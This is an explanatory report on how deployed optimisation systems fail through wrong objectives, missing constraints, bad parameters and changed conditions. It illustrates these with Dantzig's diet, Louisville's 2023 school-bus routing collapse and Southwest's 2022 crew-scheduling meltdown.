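# How automated optimisation systems fail after deployment

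## What automated optimisers are and where they can go wrong

An automated optimiser is a computer system that searches possible choices for the one that scores best on a stated measure, within stated limits. Airlines use optimisers to assign crews to flights, school districts to plan bus routes, trading firms to split large orders, and websites to decide which posts appear first. The measure is the system's *objective*. The limits are its *constraints*, such as the number of seats on a bus. The numbers it uses as facts about the world, such as the seconds a bus spends at each stop, are its *parameters*. People supply all of these, directly or through data. If these inputs do not match the world, a search that works perfectly can still return a harmful plan.

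The textbook case is the diet problem, which is to find the cheapest menu that meets a person's nutritional needs. NEOS Guide's *The Diet Problem*, a teaching page on optimisation, has a version with three foods. A serving of corn costs 18 cents, milk 23 cents and wheat bread 5 cents. The day's menu must supply 2,000 to 2,250 calories and 5,000 to 50,000 units of vitamin A. Milk is the cheapest source of vitamin A and bread the cheapest source of calories, so with only those limits, the cheapest menu is ten servings of milk and about twelve of bread, for $2.91. Few people would eat that for long, and modellers can add limits on servings to make the menu more palatable.

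George Dantzig, the mathematician who devised the standard method for solving such problems, once let a computer choose his meals (Dantzig, 1990, *The Diet Problem*). When his doctor advised him to lose weight in the early 1950s, he capped his intake at 1,500 calories a day and set the program to choose from some 500 foods to maximise the feeling of fullness. Because fullness has no unit, he used a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for the thing people care about. His proxy was the weight of a food minus the weight of its water.

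When George Dantzig used a computer to plan a weight-loss diet, the first menu looked plausible except for 500 gallons of vinegar. His data source listed vinegar as containing no water, so every gallon counted as filling. He removed vinegar, and the next menu called for 200 bouillon cubes a day. His doctor explained that the nutritional requirements set no limit on salt because most people had enough sense not to eat too much of it. Dantzig capped the cubes at three, and the next menu contained two pounds of bran. When he capped the bran, two pounds of molasses replaced it. After each fix, the next menu exposed another flaw in the model. His wife Anne finally picked the good ideas out of the menus herself, and he lost 22 pounds. Conversable Economist's *When George Dantzig Optimized His Personal Diet Problem* (2025) draws the lesson that computers, and now artificial intelligence, solve the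 problem as people have stated it.

### Solvers, learned scores and agents

Dantzig's program was a *solver*. People write down the objective, the constraints and the parameters, and the software finds the best combination. Bus routing and crew scheduling mostly work this way. The faults are in what a person wrote or left out, so in principle a person can find them by reading.

A *learned score* comes from a statistical model fitted to past records, rather than a formula written by hand. The model estimates, for example, how likely a patient is to die or a claimant is to be cheating, and an institution ranks or selects people by the estimate. Here the errors come from the records, which may contain too little data on some groups or measure something other than what the institution cares about.

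An *agent* chooses actions one after another and responds to what happens. A driverless car is an agent, and so is a language model with access to a company's servers. *2026 International AI Safety Report published*, a summary from the German AI research centre DFKI, points out that unreliability is a bigger problem in agents because people have less control over what agents do.

Many real systems mix these. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) studies software that several countries have used to place refugees. A learned model estimates each person's chance of finding work in each city, and a solver then assigns people to cities without exceeding any city's capacity.

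### The general form

All of these systems do some version of the following:

*choose the x that maximises f̂(x), subject to ĝ(x) ≤ 0*

Here *x* is a possible plan, *f̂* is the objective, and *ĝ* expresses the constraints, with a value above zero meaning a breach. For a bus, *ĝ* could be riders minus seats. The hats mark estimates. The plan's effects on people depend on the true *f* and *g*, which the computer does not have, so the plan can go wrong wherever *f̂* differs from *f* or *ĝ* differs from *g*.

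| Gap | In the notation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong objective | *f̂* tracks a proxy that departs from *f* | Dry weight of food in place of fullness |
| Missing constraint | *g* contains a limit that *ĝ* lacks | No cap on salt |
| Wrong parameter | The formula is right but a number in it is wrong | Vinegar with no water in it |
| Changed conditions | *f* or *g* has moved since people built *f̂* and *ĝ* | Guidance software reused on a new rocket |
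| Other actors react | *f* and *g* depend on how people respond to *x* | Drivers following directions fill an empty street |

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer, notes in Communications of the ACM that the inertial reference software on the Ariane 4 rocket was safe there, but led to an explosion and the loss of a satellite when it was used on Ariane 5.

The navigation app Waze used light traffic as a proxy for a good route. During the Los Angeles wildfires of December 2017, it sent drivers to quiet roads. USA Today's *Waze sent commuters toward California wildfires, drivers say* (2017) explained that such roads could be quiet because everyone had fled. Los Angeles Daily News' *Waze, Google Maps make traffic matters worse during Skirball and Creek fires* (2017) reported on a motion in which a city councilman said the apps' directions had also caused congestion where officials were trying to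 close streets.

Leveson would attribute most failures to the objective and the constraints. She writes that in 40 years and hundreds of software-related accidents, she has not seen one caused by faulty coding of correct, complete and safe requirements. This is one engineer's experience, and her column is mainly about software that controls physical machinery, but it suggests checking what people asked for before looking for bugs.

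### Why optimising makes errors worse

Small errors in *f̂* and *ĝ* often do little damage when a person picks a reasonable plan that leaves some margin. An optimiser tends to use up that margin. If a tighter schedule scores better, the search will cut *slack*, the spare time, staff or capacity that absorbs errors and delays, until it reaches a constraint. A plan that sits exactly on a limit will cross it at the first unfavourable error.

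In *Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data*, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2000) tested how data errors affect optimal plans for 90 problems from a public test library. In one problem, they shifted the uncertain coefficients of a single constraint at random by 0.1%. The optimal plan then broke the constraint half the time, and the mean violation was 125% of the required amount. They also computed plans that satisfy the constraints across a range of possible data. These plans did almost as well on the objective, so it can be possible to protect against data errors with little loss, provided someone has guessed the range correctly.

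Errors in the objective cause a different problem, which *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named and analysed. Suppose a manager compares several projects using estimates of their value that are *unbiased*, meaning right on average. She picks the project with the highest estimate. That project is more likely than the others to have been overestimated, so on average it will be worth less than its estimate, even though no estimate was biased.

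When all the options are equally good and the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the average overestimate is easy to calculate, and it grows with the number of options. If each estimate has a standard error of 1, the best-looking of two options seems 0.56 better than it is, on average. The figure rises to 0.85 with three options, 1.03 with four and 1.54 with ten. If the standard error were $1 million, the best-looking of ten equally good projects would fall short of its estimate by about $1.5 million on average.

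A short proof in Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, shows that the bias never runs the other way. Write *V* for an estimate and *v* for a true value, and let *c* be the chosen option and *b* the option that is truly best. The chosen option has the highest estimate, so *V_c* ≥ *V_b*. The best option has the highest true value, so *v_b* ≥ *v_c*. Together these give

*V_c* − *v_c* ≥ *V_b* − *v_b*

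The right-hand side is the error on one fixed option, which averages zero, so the left-hand side, the overestimate on the chosen option, must average zero or more.

With ten options, the chosen option's value is overestimated most when all ten are equally good, though it then doesn't matter which one is chosen. Real differences between options shrink the overestimate. Smith and Winkler (2007), correcting their earlier figures, put it at 0.85 standard errors for three equal options, 0.54 when the true values are one standard error apart and 0.21 when they are two apart. The chance of picking the best option rises across these cases from 33% to 73% to 92%. Errors that all options share also matter less, because they shift every estimate together and don't change the ranking. But a precise estimate can make a bidder less likely to win. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, calculates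 that among ten bidders for an item worth the same to all, one with a perfect estimate wins only about once in 500 contests, when all nine rivals guess low.

The usual remedy is to adjust each estimate towards what one would have expected before the analysis, with larger adjustments for noisier estimates. Smith and Winkler showed that this removes the optimiser's curse if the prior expectations are sound. Ben-Haim objects that it is unclear in practice where those expectations come from.

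The problem is harder for learned scores, because their errors are not just noise. Bastani and colleagues simulated refugee placement so that no assignment could do better than a random one. The standard evaluation method still showed employment gains of around 60%, similar to the 22–75% in published work on real placements. That method uses a model to predict the outcomes of decisions that nobody took, and counts the predictions as results. Training separate models to choose assignments and to evaluate them does not fix this, because both make conservative predictions where data are scarce. They can therefore share the same distortions, and the evaluation then confirms the first model's mistakes. Of 55 papers on data-driven decisions that Bastani and colleagues found in *Management Science*, 53 relied on this kind of evaluation.

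None of this proves that the real placements failed. After seeing the critique, one of the teams behind the matching software developed estimates that do not rely on a predictive model, to establish the software's gains properly.

### Goodhart's law, distribution shift and feedback loops

The usual statement of *Goodhart's law* is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The economist Charles Goodhart's 1975 remark, quoted in *Embedded Agency* (2019), was about statistical regularities that break down once someone uses them for control. How much harm follows depends on the errors in the measure, or proxy. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) treats the proxy as the true goal plus a discrepancy. If the goal and the discrepancy are independent and follow bell curves, and the goal varies more, pushing the proxy up keeps raising the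 goal. When the goal's variance is three times the discrepancy's, the goal rises by about three-quarters of each further gain in the proxy. This relationship changes when extreme discrepancies are common enough to dominate the top scores. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) separates a weak form of the law, where more pressure on the proxy is useless, from a strong form, where it damages the goal.

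*Distribution shift* is a difference between the conditions a system was built on and those it is used in. It can come from outside the system, as when a hospital begins to treat different patients. The optimiser can also cause it by recommending decisions unlike those in the historical data, and a model that was accurate about the old decisions may be badly wrong about the new ones. *External validation*, which means testing a model on data from places or times that its builders did not use, can expose the first kind of shift. It is less effective at exposing the second, because the outcomes of the new decisions have not been recorded anywhere.

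In a *feedback loop*, a system's outputs change its later inputs. Arbuzov models a team of twelve that hires its own replacements. Seven members are of one type and five of another, and each member slightly prefers candidates of their own type. People leave at random, so the majority accounts for seven-twelfths of departures on average. If it wins more than seven-twelfths of the new posts, it grows and has more votes on the next hire. In the model, giving both types equal seats on the hiring panel removes the advantage of a majority that arose by chance. Learned scores can also create a feedback loop. For example, when a fraud model's scores are used to choose whom to investigate, they affect whose fraud enters the records that train the next model.

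### Unintended failures in real use

This report covers *unintended* failures, which excludes attacks and deliberate misuse. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) classes a failure as intentional when an active adversary tries to subvert the system, and describes a failure without an adversary as a "formally correct but completely unsafe outcome". Harm that results from people's ordinary reactions to a system is also unintended, as when drivers follow directions into a closed street. A harm can be unintended even if the designers could have foreseen it.

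*Post-deployment* means in real use. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a catalogue of risks from AI, applies the label to risks that occur after developers have trained and released a model. The label specifies only when a failure occurs, and the cause often arises much earlier. For example, the entry for vinegar was wrong before Dantzig's computer ran.

Failures in use can also be divided into robustness failures and safety failures. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines robustness as a system's ability to "maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances", and safety as not endangering life, health, property or the environment under defined conditions. These definitions overlap because NIST also expects a robust system to limit harm in unexpected settings. For clarity, this report separates them.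 A *robustness failure* is a breakdown in performance when conditions differ from those planned for, and a *safety failure* is harm to people, their property or their rights, whether or not the system performs as specified.

Leveson gives the example of a chemical plant that makes its product very reliably while polluting the land around it. If the plant keeps up its output through heatwaves, staff shortages and poor raw materials, it is robust, and its robustness makes it pollute more. A plant that stops whenever its supplies vary is not robust, but it harms nobody if nobody depends on it. When people do depend on a system, as children depend on a school bus, a robustness failure can become a safety failure within a day.

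## School bus routes in Louisville, 2023

Jefferson County Public Schools, which serves Louisville, is Kentucky's largest school district, with about 93,000 pupils. On 9 August 2023 it opened the school year with new bus routes from AlphaRoute, a Massachusetts company that grew out of a project between researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and Boston's public schools. Buses failed to collect some children that morning, and others did not get home until nearly 10 pm. The district closed its schools to rework the plan, and pupils missed more than a week of classes before they began returning in stages, according to *The tech company touting its MIT connection that stranded Kentucky school kids* (Loller, O'Brien and Schreiner, 2023).

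Most of the evidence about the causes comes from Prismatic Services' *An Assessment of the Transportation Program and the Transportation Activities*, an audit that the district commissioned and received in March 2024. AlphaRoute disputes several of its findings. Prismatic examined the buses' GPS records for 9 August and found that 68% of the logged morning arrivals were after the school's starting bell. The share was 45% at schools that started at 7:40 and 74% at those that started at 8:40. In the afternoon, 16% of arrivals were more than 45 minutes after dismissal. Some of these readings may be false, because the district had set up the tracking software badly and some bus depots are close to schools, but Prismatic thinks it unlikely that all are.

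### Three changes at once

The district did not have enough drivers. It ended the 2022–23 school year with 731 routes and wanted to cut them to about 600, with a pool of 650 drivers. In November 2022, its staff expected it to start the next school year with about 550 drivers.

Staggering school start times reduces the number of drivers needed, because a bus can drop off one school's pupils and go out again for another's. The district had two main start times and moved to three, at 7:40, 8:40 and 9:40. It also hoped to let teenagers start later, which research on adolescent sleep supports. AlphaRoute offered to optimise the start times and routes together. The district hired the company in June 2021 without competitive bidding and eventually paid it $858,167.

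Meanwhile, the district was changing which schools children could attend. Many pupils in West Louisville had been able to attend only schools far from home. According to a 2020 report to the school board, 94% of pupils of colour had to leave their community for school, compared with 6% of white pupils. The new plan let West Louisville families choose between a nearby school and a distant one. To avoid uprooting children, it applied at first only to newcomers and to those entering kindergarten, sixth grade or ninth grade. Other pupils could stay at their current schools, so the buses had to serve both the old and new school boundaries.

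Staff estimated that school choice would need 100 more routes, and AlphaRoute estimated 125 from its modelling. Prismatic found no sign that the board saw either figure before it approved the plan. The district was adding work for its buses while trying to run fewer of them, and it relied on the optimiser to make that possible. It had intended to change start times at a few schools in August 2022, which would have tested part of the plan, but it dropped that step and launched everything together a year later.

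### How guesses became parameters

AlphaRoute asked the district to fill in a spreadsheet of objectives, limits and operating figures. The district's representative put question marks after three of the answers. Prismatic thought this was probably because the representative did not know what figures the district was using. AlphaRoute then added its own notes, which the table compares with the district's answers for the first of four planning scenarios.

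| Parameter or limit | District's answer | AlphaRoute's note |
|---|---|---|
| Time per stop | "60?" seconds | 30 seconds |
| Extra time per pupil at a stop | "10?" seconds | 5 seconds |
| Arrival before the opening bell | "15–20?" minutes | 5 minutes |
| Wait at a school before the next run | Probably 5–10 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Arrival before the dismissal bell | Ideally 15–20 minutes, though some could come later | 0 minutes |
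| Longest ride | 60 minutes had been the target, since extended because of the driver shortage | 70 minutes, or 90 for magnet schools |
| Pupils per bus | 66, ideally without three to a seat | 60 for middle schools, 55 for high schools |

Magnet schools are specialised schools that draw pupils from across the district, so their bus rides tend to be long.

Shorter stops and later arrivals let the optimiser fit more runs into a morning, and longer permitted rides let one bus cover a larger area. Prismatic concluded that these changes made it easier to find a plan with few buses, and probably made the routes harder to complete as planned. The limits on bus loads, however, increased the number of buses needed because each bus could carry fewer pupils.

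The effect of the stop times is easy to calculate. Suppose a run has 15 stops and picks up 50 pupils. These counts are illustrative and do not describe an actual Louisville route. The time spent at stops is then:

- on the district's figures, 15 × 60 + 50 × 10 = 1,400 seconds, or 23 minutes 20 seconds
- on AlphaRoute's figures, 15 × 30 + 50 × 5 = 700 seconds, or 11 minutes 40 seconds

If the district's figures are right, the bus falls 11 minutes 40 seconds behind on every run. Suppose it makes three such runs, each scheduled to arrive five minutes before the bell, with no spare time between them.

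| Run | Opening bell | Planned arrival | Actual arrival | Minutes late for the bell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 7:40 | 7:35 | About 7:47 | 7 |
| Second | 8:40 | 8:35 | About 8:58 | 18 |
| Third | 9:40 | 9:35 | 10:10 | 30 |

By the third run the bus is 35 minutes behind schedule. If the plan had aimed to arrive 15 minutes before each bell, the first run would have been on time despite the error, but the third would still have been 20 minutes late. Accidents, roadworks and wrong turns would add to the delay.

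In the notation of the previous section, the plan satisfies *ĝ* but violates *g*. The error was in the inputs before the search began, so this was not a case of the optimiser's curse. An error that makes every stop look too short accumulates over a long route instead of averaging out.

The size of the error is uncertain because the district's figures were also guesses. The GPS data show that lateness grew through the morning, which fits the calculation, but any problem that delays a bus on each run would produce the same pattern. For example, some drivers were new to their areas, and staff had added thousands of stops. The parameters are therefore a plausible cause of part of the delay, but the records do not show how much.

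AlphaRoute also restated the objective. The district had written that it wanted to increase efficiency "in order to improve student experience", and gave later starts for older pupils, less crowded buses and shorter rides as examples. AlphaRoute wrote that it would reduce the number of buses and move certain groups of schools to earlier or later times, but did not mention crowding or the length of rides. If the objective is the number of buses and the limit on rides is 70 minutes, a plan that gives a child a 69-minute ride scores as well as one with a 20-minute ride that uses the same number of buses. Not all older pupils got a later start, as ten high schools and twelve middle schools still began at 7:40.

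### Too little slack

Before 2023, Louisville's drivers usually made two runs each morning and two each afternoon, or three if they also served an early childhood school. By January 2024, 382 of the 554 morning buses had at least three runs. In the afternoon, 548 of 564 buses had at least three, and 324 had four or five. A delay on one run carries over to the next, so each extra run makes a bus more likely to be late for the schools at the end of its route.

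Some buses also had to serve several schools that started at the same time. Bus 1332 was due to take pupils to three schools with a 7:40 start. Prismatic's staff saw it leave the first school at 6:50, 50 minutes before the bell. In the afternoon, such a bus cannot be at every school for dismissal, so teachers have to stay and supervise the waiting children.

The plan allowed buses to drop pupils off up to 40 minutes before school and collect them up to 40 minutes after it ended. Some district staff told Prismatic they believed AlphaRoute knew this was for exceptional cases. However, the spreadsheet gave 40 minutes without qualification in one scenario and an hour in two others, and AlphaRoute's draft schedule of January 2023 treated 40 minutes as generally acceptable. The district's previous plan had allowed 55 minutes, so the figure was not unusual for Louisville, but problems arose when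 the optimiser used it widely. People who want an allowance to be used rarely have to set a penalty for using it or a cap on how often it can be used, because otherwise the optimiser treats the 40th minute the same as the first.

The optimiser also saved buses by *unmirroring* the routes, so that the afternoon run did not retrace the morning one. A child might have a different stop, bus and driver in the morning and afternoon. The district had permitted this in the spreadsheet, in some scenarios "as needed to reduce bus count". AlphaRoute told Prismatic that mirrored routes add 10% to the number of buses, but gave no evidence for the figure. Prismatic estimated that 80% to 90% of the new runs were unmirrored, in a district that had not worked this way before. Drivers could no longer learn a route in the morning and repeat it in the afternoon. When a coordinator at one bus compound added a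 stop for a child, another compound might be running the return trip, and the coordinator had no easy way to find out which one.

The new plan also used depots, where children from one area change to buses for different schools, much less. Prismatic estimated that depots had served at least half of all runs before 2023 and fewer than a fifth afterwards. Although the plan used fewer buses, the fleet drove 45% more miles in December 2023 than in December 2022, over the same number of school days. Some of the increase may be due to pupils who kept their old schools under the new boundaries, but Prismatic thinks that unmirroring and the reduced use of depots probably mattered more.

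One of the errors in the data worked in the other direction, by overstating how many pupils would ride. The district gave AlphaRoute a list of every pupil *eligible* for a bus, although many never ride. It had limited counts of actual riders, which the state requires once a year, but there is no sign that anyone used them in the optimisation. One district leader told Prismatic that the district relied on "gut feeling" about ridership. AlphaRoute asked for ridership data only in June 2023, after the start times were settled. In December 2023 drivers counted about 51,000 morning riders, roughly four-fifths of the 62,700 eligible pupils. Planning for pupils who do not ride wastes seats. A district that knows its ridership can assign more pupils to a bus than the bus has seats and so free up other buses, as Anne Arundel County in Maryland does.

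Fewer riders also take less time to load, which offsets a little of the underestimate in the planned stop times. If only 40 of the 50 pupils in the worked example turn up and the bus still makes all its stops, the shortfall over three runs drops from 35 minutes to 30.

Staffing also had little slack. In early July AlphaRoute reported a plan that needed 567 buses, but the district had earlier forecast that it would have about 550 drivers. If that forecast was right, the district could not have staffed the whole plan even with nobody off sick.

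### Warnings before the first day

The people who knew the roads best were the last to see the routes. AlphaRoute dealt mainly with the district's head of mapping and a retired chief of staff who had returned as a consultant. Months before the launch, the transportation director asked to join the planning, and the district refused. Kentucky's education department had recommended in 2020 that the district include its transportation department in discussions of school choice.

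AlphaRoute's updates during planning did not give the district enough detail to judge the routes. In January 2023 the company reported a solution with about 570 buses, "longer walking distances" and "longer time on bus for students". It did not say how many children would be affected or how much longer their journeys would be. The district did not ask a few drivers to test sample routes in the spring, although this could have shown whether 30 seconds per stop was realistic.

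When the transport coordinators saw the finished routes in mid-July, they found many problems and worked 35 days in a row trying to fix them. In Prismatic's survey of 109 principals, 77% recalled major concerns when they first saw their routes, and nearly all of those with concerns had told someone. When one school's team pointed out that some of its buses were due more than an hour after dismissal, central office staff essentially told them to see what happened on the first day.

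Several days before 9 August, the district's leaders had an internal list of more than 70 schools where they expected buses to be 20 to 30 minutes late. The failure on the first day was therefore largely foreseeable. By then the leaders had only poor options, because the old routes did not fit the new start times and the district had no tested backup plan. They went ahead with the new routes and put no extra staff on the telephone line for parents.

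### Replies from AlphaRoute and the district

In the days after the failure, AlphaRoute pointed to about 5,000 stops the district had added to its plan. It said staff had not updated travel times on some routes or adjusted the buses' later trips. The superintendent, Marty Pollio, also said the district had not allowed enough time for the new stops, and told reporters, "We do not have room for error now." Loller and colleagues reported that he took responsibility and declined to blame the company.

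Prismatic Services accepted that the district had added the stops, but argued that many of them were needed to repair AlphaRoute's plan. It estimated that about 3,000 were for some 1,500 children who had kept their old schools and had no stops, and 1,250 were for children who had a stop only in the morning or only in the afternoon. Another 200 were for two schools that the plan had mostly left out. With some smaller items, the estimates total 5,018 stops, almost the whole increase. Neither AlphaRoute nor the district could tell Prismatic exactly why staff had added each group of stops.

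The extra stops could explain some of the lateness, but perhaps not most of it. Half of them were in the morning, or between four and five per bus. At a minute each, they would delay a bus by about five minutes, plus any detours. A few routes may have had far more extra stops than the average.

AlphaRoute's chief executive, John Hanlon, told LPM News, a Louisville public radio newsroom, that the finding about the two schools was "100% untrue". He said the company had built complete routes for every school and that fewer than 100 pupils lacked a morning or afternoon stop. Different ways of counting cannot explain the gap between 100 pupils and well over 1,500, and the route files as AlphaRoute delivered them would be the best evidence of who is right.

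The two companies also disagree about the dates. Prismatic wrote that the district had expected routes to review in March and May, and received the final ones on 17 July. Hanlon said that AlphaRoute had delivered a package in May that was meant to be final. He said the district then asked for a new solution based on new pupil data but did not send the data until mid-June, and that the routes were ready on 7 July.

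There is some support for both accounts. Emails that LPM News obtained show that the district's mapping manager sent AlphaRoute data files on 13 June for what he called the "final scenario". But when the May routes arrived, he had described them to colleagues as the "first round of routing". Prismatic told LPM News that the May files were incomplete and that AlphaRoute had shared them so that staff could check the stop locations (*JCPS busing contractor disputes audit findings in report sent to school board*, 2024). Late data from the district probably delayed the final routes. On either account, the transport staff had only about a month to check a plan that changed almost everything.

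Hanlon's most serious charge was that Prismatic was a competitor with an interest in making AlphaRoute look bad. Prismatic advises school districts on start times and routing, and one of its clients is Anne Arundel County, Maryland, which the audit uses as a comparison. Prismatic's founder, Tatia Prieto, replied that the firm "sells neither algorithms nor routing software" and had disclosed the Maryland work when it bid for the audit. The conflict is a good reason to be careful with Prismatic's judgements, such as its view that Louisville's bus system was no more complex than others. It matters less for the parameters, which come from a spreadsheet that both the district and AlphaRoute filled in. LPM News reported no objection from AlphaRoute to the stop times.

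In a 20-page response, the district's managers agreed with nearly all of Prismatic's recommendations but rejected many of the statements that Prieto, the auditor, had made to the school board, according to LPM News' *Pollio, top JCPS staff send board a formal response to transportation audit*. Rob Fulk, the district's operations chief, called Prieto's claim that the district was only 17 drivers short "patently false".

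### Earlier trouble in Ohio and later cuts in Louisville

Two school districts in neighbouring Ohio had already had problems with AlphaRoute. Columbus started using its routes in the autumn of 2022 under a three-year, $1.6 million contract. The district could not make adjustments quickly with the company's software and went back to its previous system during the school year. Cincinnati hired AlphaRoute in April 2022, was dissatisfied, and had to redo the routes and check each stop in person. Loller and colleagues also found that Boston, where the company's methods originated, had made only limited use of routing software.

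Prismatic Services criticised Louisville for not checking references. The district signed its first contract with AlphaRoute in June 2021, before the trouble in Ohio, so a check then could not have uncovered it. But the district signed a further agreement in November 2022 and did not approve the new start times until March 2023. If it had called Columbus that winter, it could have learned that staff there were struggling to edit the routes. Louisville's staff would need to edit theirs in a hurry the following summer.

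Buses were still often late months after schools reopened. In the survey of principals that winter, 56% of those at schools with the earliest start times said their last morning bus arrived by the bell. The figure was 3% at schools starting between 8:40 and 9:30, and zero at later schools. Prismatic Services visited 12 schools in January 2024 and found late buses at 10 of them, with little difference between start times. Its second report, *An Assessment of the Transportation Program and Transportation Activities*, found that at least one bus was late at six of the nine schools Prismatic visited in the morning that spring. By then the district was counting riders but not using the counts to adjust routes, and it was not tracking on-time arrivals across the district.

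In April 2024 the school board voted to cut bus transport to magnet schools, LPM News reported. Families who had chosen a magnet school expecting bus service had to find other transport or change schools. Critics said the cut was unfair to pupils whose families could not afford private transport. The district has since restored stops for some of the pupils who lost them.

The district chose Traversa as its next routing software, at a cost of nearly $1.2 million, and introduced it in stages. It began with summer school in May 2025 and planned to add only pupils with special needs in the 2025–26 school year. Regular routes would follow in 2026–27, giving staff time to test the system and learn to use it. The local television station WDRB (2025) reported that Fulk told the board the district would "go very, very slow in using this".

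## Airline crew schedules at Southwest and IndiGo

Louisville's parameters were too optimistic from the start, but an airline's crew plan can start out accurate and become wrong within hours if a storm leaves pilots in the wrong cities. Airlines repair such plans with a *crew-recovery solver*. It uses the remaining flights, the location of each pilot and flight attendant, and the hours each may still legally work to search for assignments that cover as many flights as possible at a reasonable cost. It can give a flight to a crew with hours to spare, call in a reserve crew, or fly a crew as passengers to a waiting plane (*deadheading*).

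Cancellations spread because each crew is assigned a sequence of flights. Southwest's chief operating officer, Andrew Watterson, told a US Senate committee that the airline's crews generally work three days at a time across the network (*Strengthening Airline Operations and Consumer Protections*, 2023). If a crew cannot leave its home base on the first day, its later flights have no crew, even in cities with good weather. A quarter of Southwest's flight crews were based at Denver and Chicago Midway, the two airports that Winter Storm Elliott hit hardest in December 2022.

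### Two optimisers with inconsistent plans

Southwest used separate programs for its aircraft and its crews. Baker helped dispatchers decide which flights to cancel and how to reroute planes and passengers. SkySolver, a General Electric product that Southwest had customised, reassigned the crews.

Southwest's dispatchers had built Baker with the airline's developers, and it had a good record. Deloitte's admiring case study, *Southwest Airlines Baker Group*, lists the group's main measures of success as punctuality, the cancellation rate and the share of passengers who reach their destination, none of which covers crews. The number of passengers delayed by two hours or more fell by 95% over two years. Deloitte reports that dispatchers could see how a cancellation would affect crews, but the president of the pilots' union, Casey Murray (2023), told the Senate committee in *Strengthening Airline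 Operations and Consumer Protections* that Baker had minimal crew programming. These statements can both be true, because a tool can display the effect on crews without treating a missing crew as a constraint.

According to Murray, Baker's recovery plan during the storm did not match the crews available, and SkySolver's separate solutions for pilots and flight attendants could contradict it. In a hypothetical example of how this loses flights, one plane can operate either a long flight with 150 passengers or a short one with 120, and the only available crew has enough hours left for just the short one. The aircraft optimiser keeps the long flight because it has more passengers, and cancels the short one. The crew optimiser then finds no crew that can legally fly the long flight. By the time staff notice, the passengers on the short flight have gone home, so the airline loses both flights.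 Each program solved its own problem correctly, but a single search over planes and crews together would have kept the short flight.

### From late cancellations to scheduling by hand

Southwest normally cancels flights in batches, well before departure, which gives crew schedulers a fairly stable list to work from. On 21 December the cold in Denver was worse than forecast. De-icing fell behind and ground equipment froze. Communication between the operations centre, the airports and the crew schedulers deteriorated, and the airline began cancelling flights frequently and at short notice.

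By 22 December the schedulers had built plans for the next day around the delays they knew of, but new cancellations forced them to start again. Changes piled up faster than they could record them, so the crew records no longer matched where people were. Watterson testified that the software could not reassign crews without up-to-date schedules. CIO Dive reported that the tool was designed to manage upcoming assignments, not past ones. It could not work through a large backlog of broken schedules to establish the crews' current situation, which it needed to plan new assignments.

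Schedulers fell back on manual work. Fortune (2022) described staff telephoning to find pilots and flight attendants while crews trying to report in waited on hold, some for eight hours or more. Some crews had no hotel rooms, which delayed the rest they needed before flying again. Over Christmas, the schedulers told dispatchers they could take no more enquiries.

The delays also created a feedback loop. Planes without crews occupied gates that arriving planes needed. Southwest cancelled more flights to prevent gridlock at airports, and these cancellations undid the crew plans that schedulers had just finished, according to The Wall Street Journal's *How Southwest Airlines Melted Down* (2022). Executives believed several times they had the problem under control.

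On 26 December Southwest stopped trying to repair its schedule gradually. Southwest Airlines (2023) reports that it cut the schedule to about 1,500 departures a day, from a holiday peak of about 4,000, while it moved planes and crews back into position. Normal service resumed on 30 December. Murray criticised the airline for cancelling flights that its systems showed as having no crew, although very few of them lacked an assigned captain and first officer.

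Southwest cancelled about 16,700 flights between 21 and 29 December, roughly half its schedule, and stranded about 2 million passengers. The union counted 517 empty flights to reposition planes, some on routes where Southwest had cancelled the passenger flights. Between 1,000 and 2,500 pilots a day were flying as passengers to be repositioned. Southwest had enough pilots, but it could not match them to planes fast enough. The airline put the cost at about $825 million, according to The Air Current's *Southwest Airlines and the anatomy of an IT meltdown* (2023).

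The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Consent Order* (2023) imposed a $140 million penalty on Southwest for poor telephone service, late flight notifications and slow refunds. The department closed a separate investigation into unrealistic scheduling without a finding either way, so the penalty is not evidence about the software. Southwest owed the Treasury only $35 million in cash, because it received $33 million in credit for frequent-flyer points it had already given to passengers and $72 million for promising $90 million in future vouchers. It had paid $24 million of the cash when the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Consent Order* (2025) replaced the last $11 million with a credit for investment in the airline's operations centre, including better optimisers for aircraft and crew recovery.

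### What the union and the company blamed

Watterson told the senators that the root cause was a lack of winter resilience, with too little de-icing capacity and equipment that could not stand the cold. He said this "started the dominoes falling", FlightGlobal reported, and the crew system was the last to fall. CNN reported that the chief executive, Bob Jordan, said the software had "generally worked as designed", and that the company chose to upgrade it instead of replacing it.

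Murray also listed poor preparation for the storm as a cause, and added that the airline had failed to modernise crew scheduling and that its managers had ignored years of warnings. In a podcast on 7 November 2022, he had said he feared the airline was "one thunderstorm" away from a complete meltdown.

The two sides therefore agree on what happened first but not on how much the rest mattered. The dates favour the union, because Southwest's near-total shutdowns at Denver and Midway were over by the end of 23 December, yet the airline cancelled most of its flights from the 27th to the 29th. Frozen equipment can explain the first wave of cancellations much better than the last. Southwest had a similar collapse without any ice in October 2021, when storms in Florida led to more than 2,200 cancellations, although The Air Current notes that the airline was acutely short of crews at the time. During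 the 2022 disruption, Southwest's head of crew scheduling told employees that the company had long known the limits of its tools. Still, better de-icing might have kept the backlog small enough for those tools to handle.

Murray also testified that other airlines used the same General Electric product during the storm "without issue". He did not name them, but Watterson accepted that other airlines had coped with the weather. If Murray is right, a severe storm alone was not enough to make the solver fail. Murray blamed Southwest's outdated scheduling practices and its patchwork of systems. The concentration of crews at two airports hit by the storm probably mattered too, as did Southwest's network, in which planes fly from city to city instead of returning to a hub. Both Murray and Watterson defended that network, however.

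Watterson, however, told the U.S. Senate Commerce Committee's *Strengthening Airline Operations and Consumer Protections* (2023) hearing that the software "had a particular fault" and that a fix would go live the next day. According to Southwest Airlines, the vendor developed a better way to clear a backlog of broken crew schedules and also gave it to other airlines. This suggests that their versions had a similar gap and that their backlogs never grew large enough to expose it. The solver's success at other airlines therefore shows only that it worked within some range of conditions, and Southwest went outside that range.

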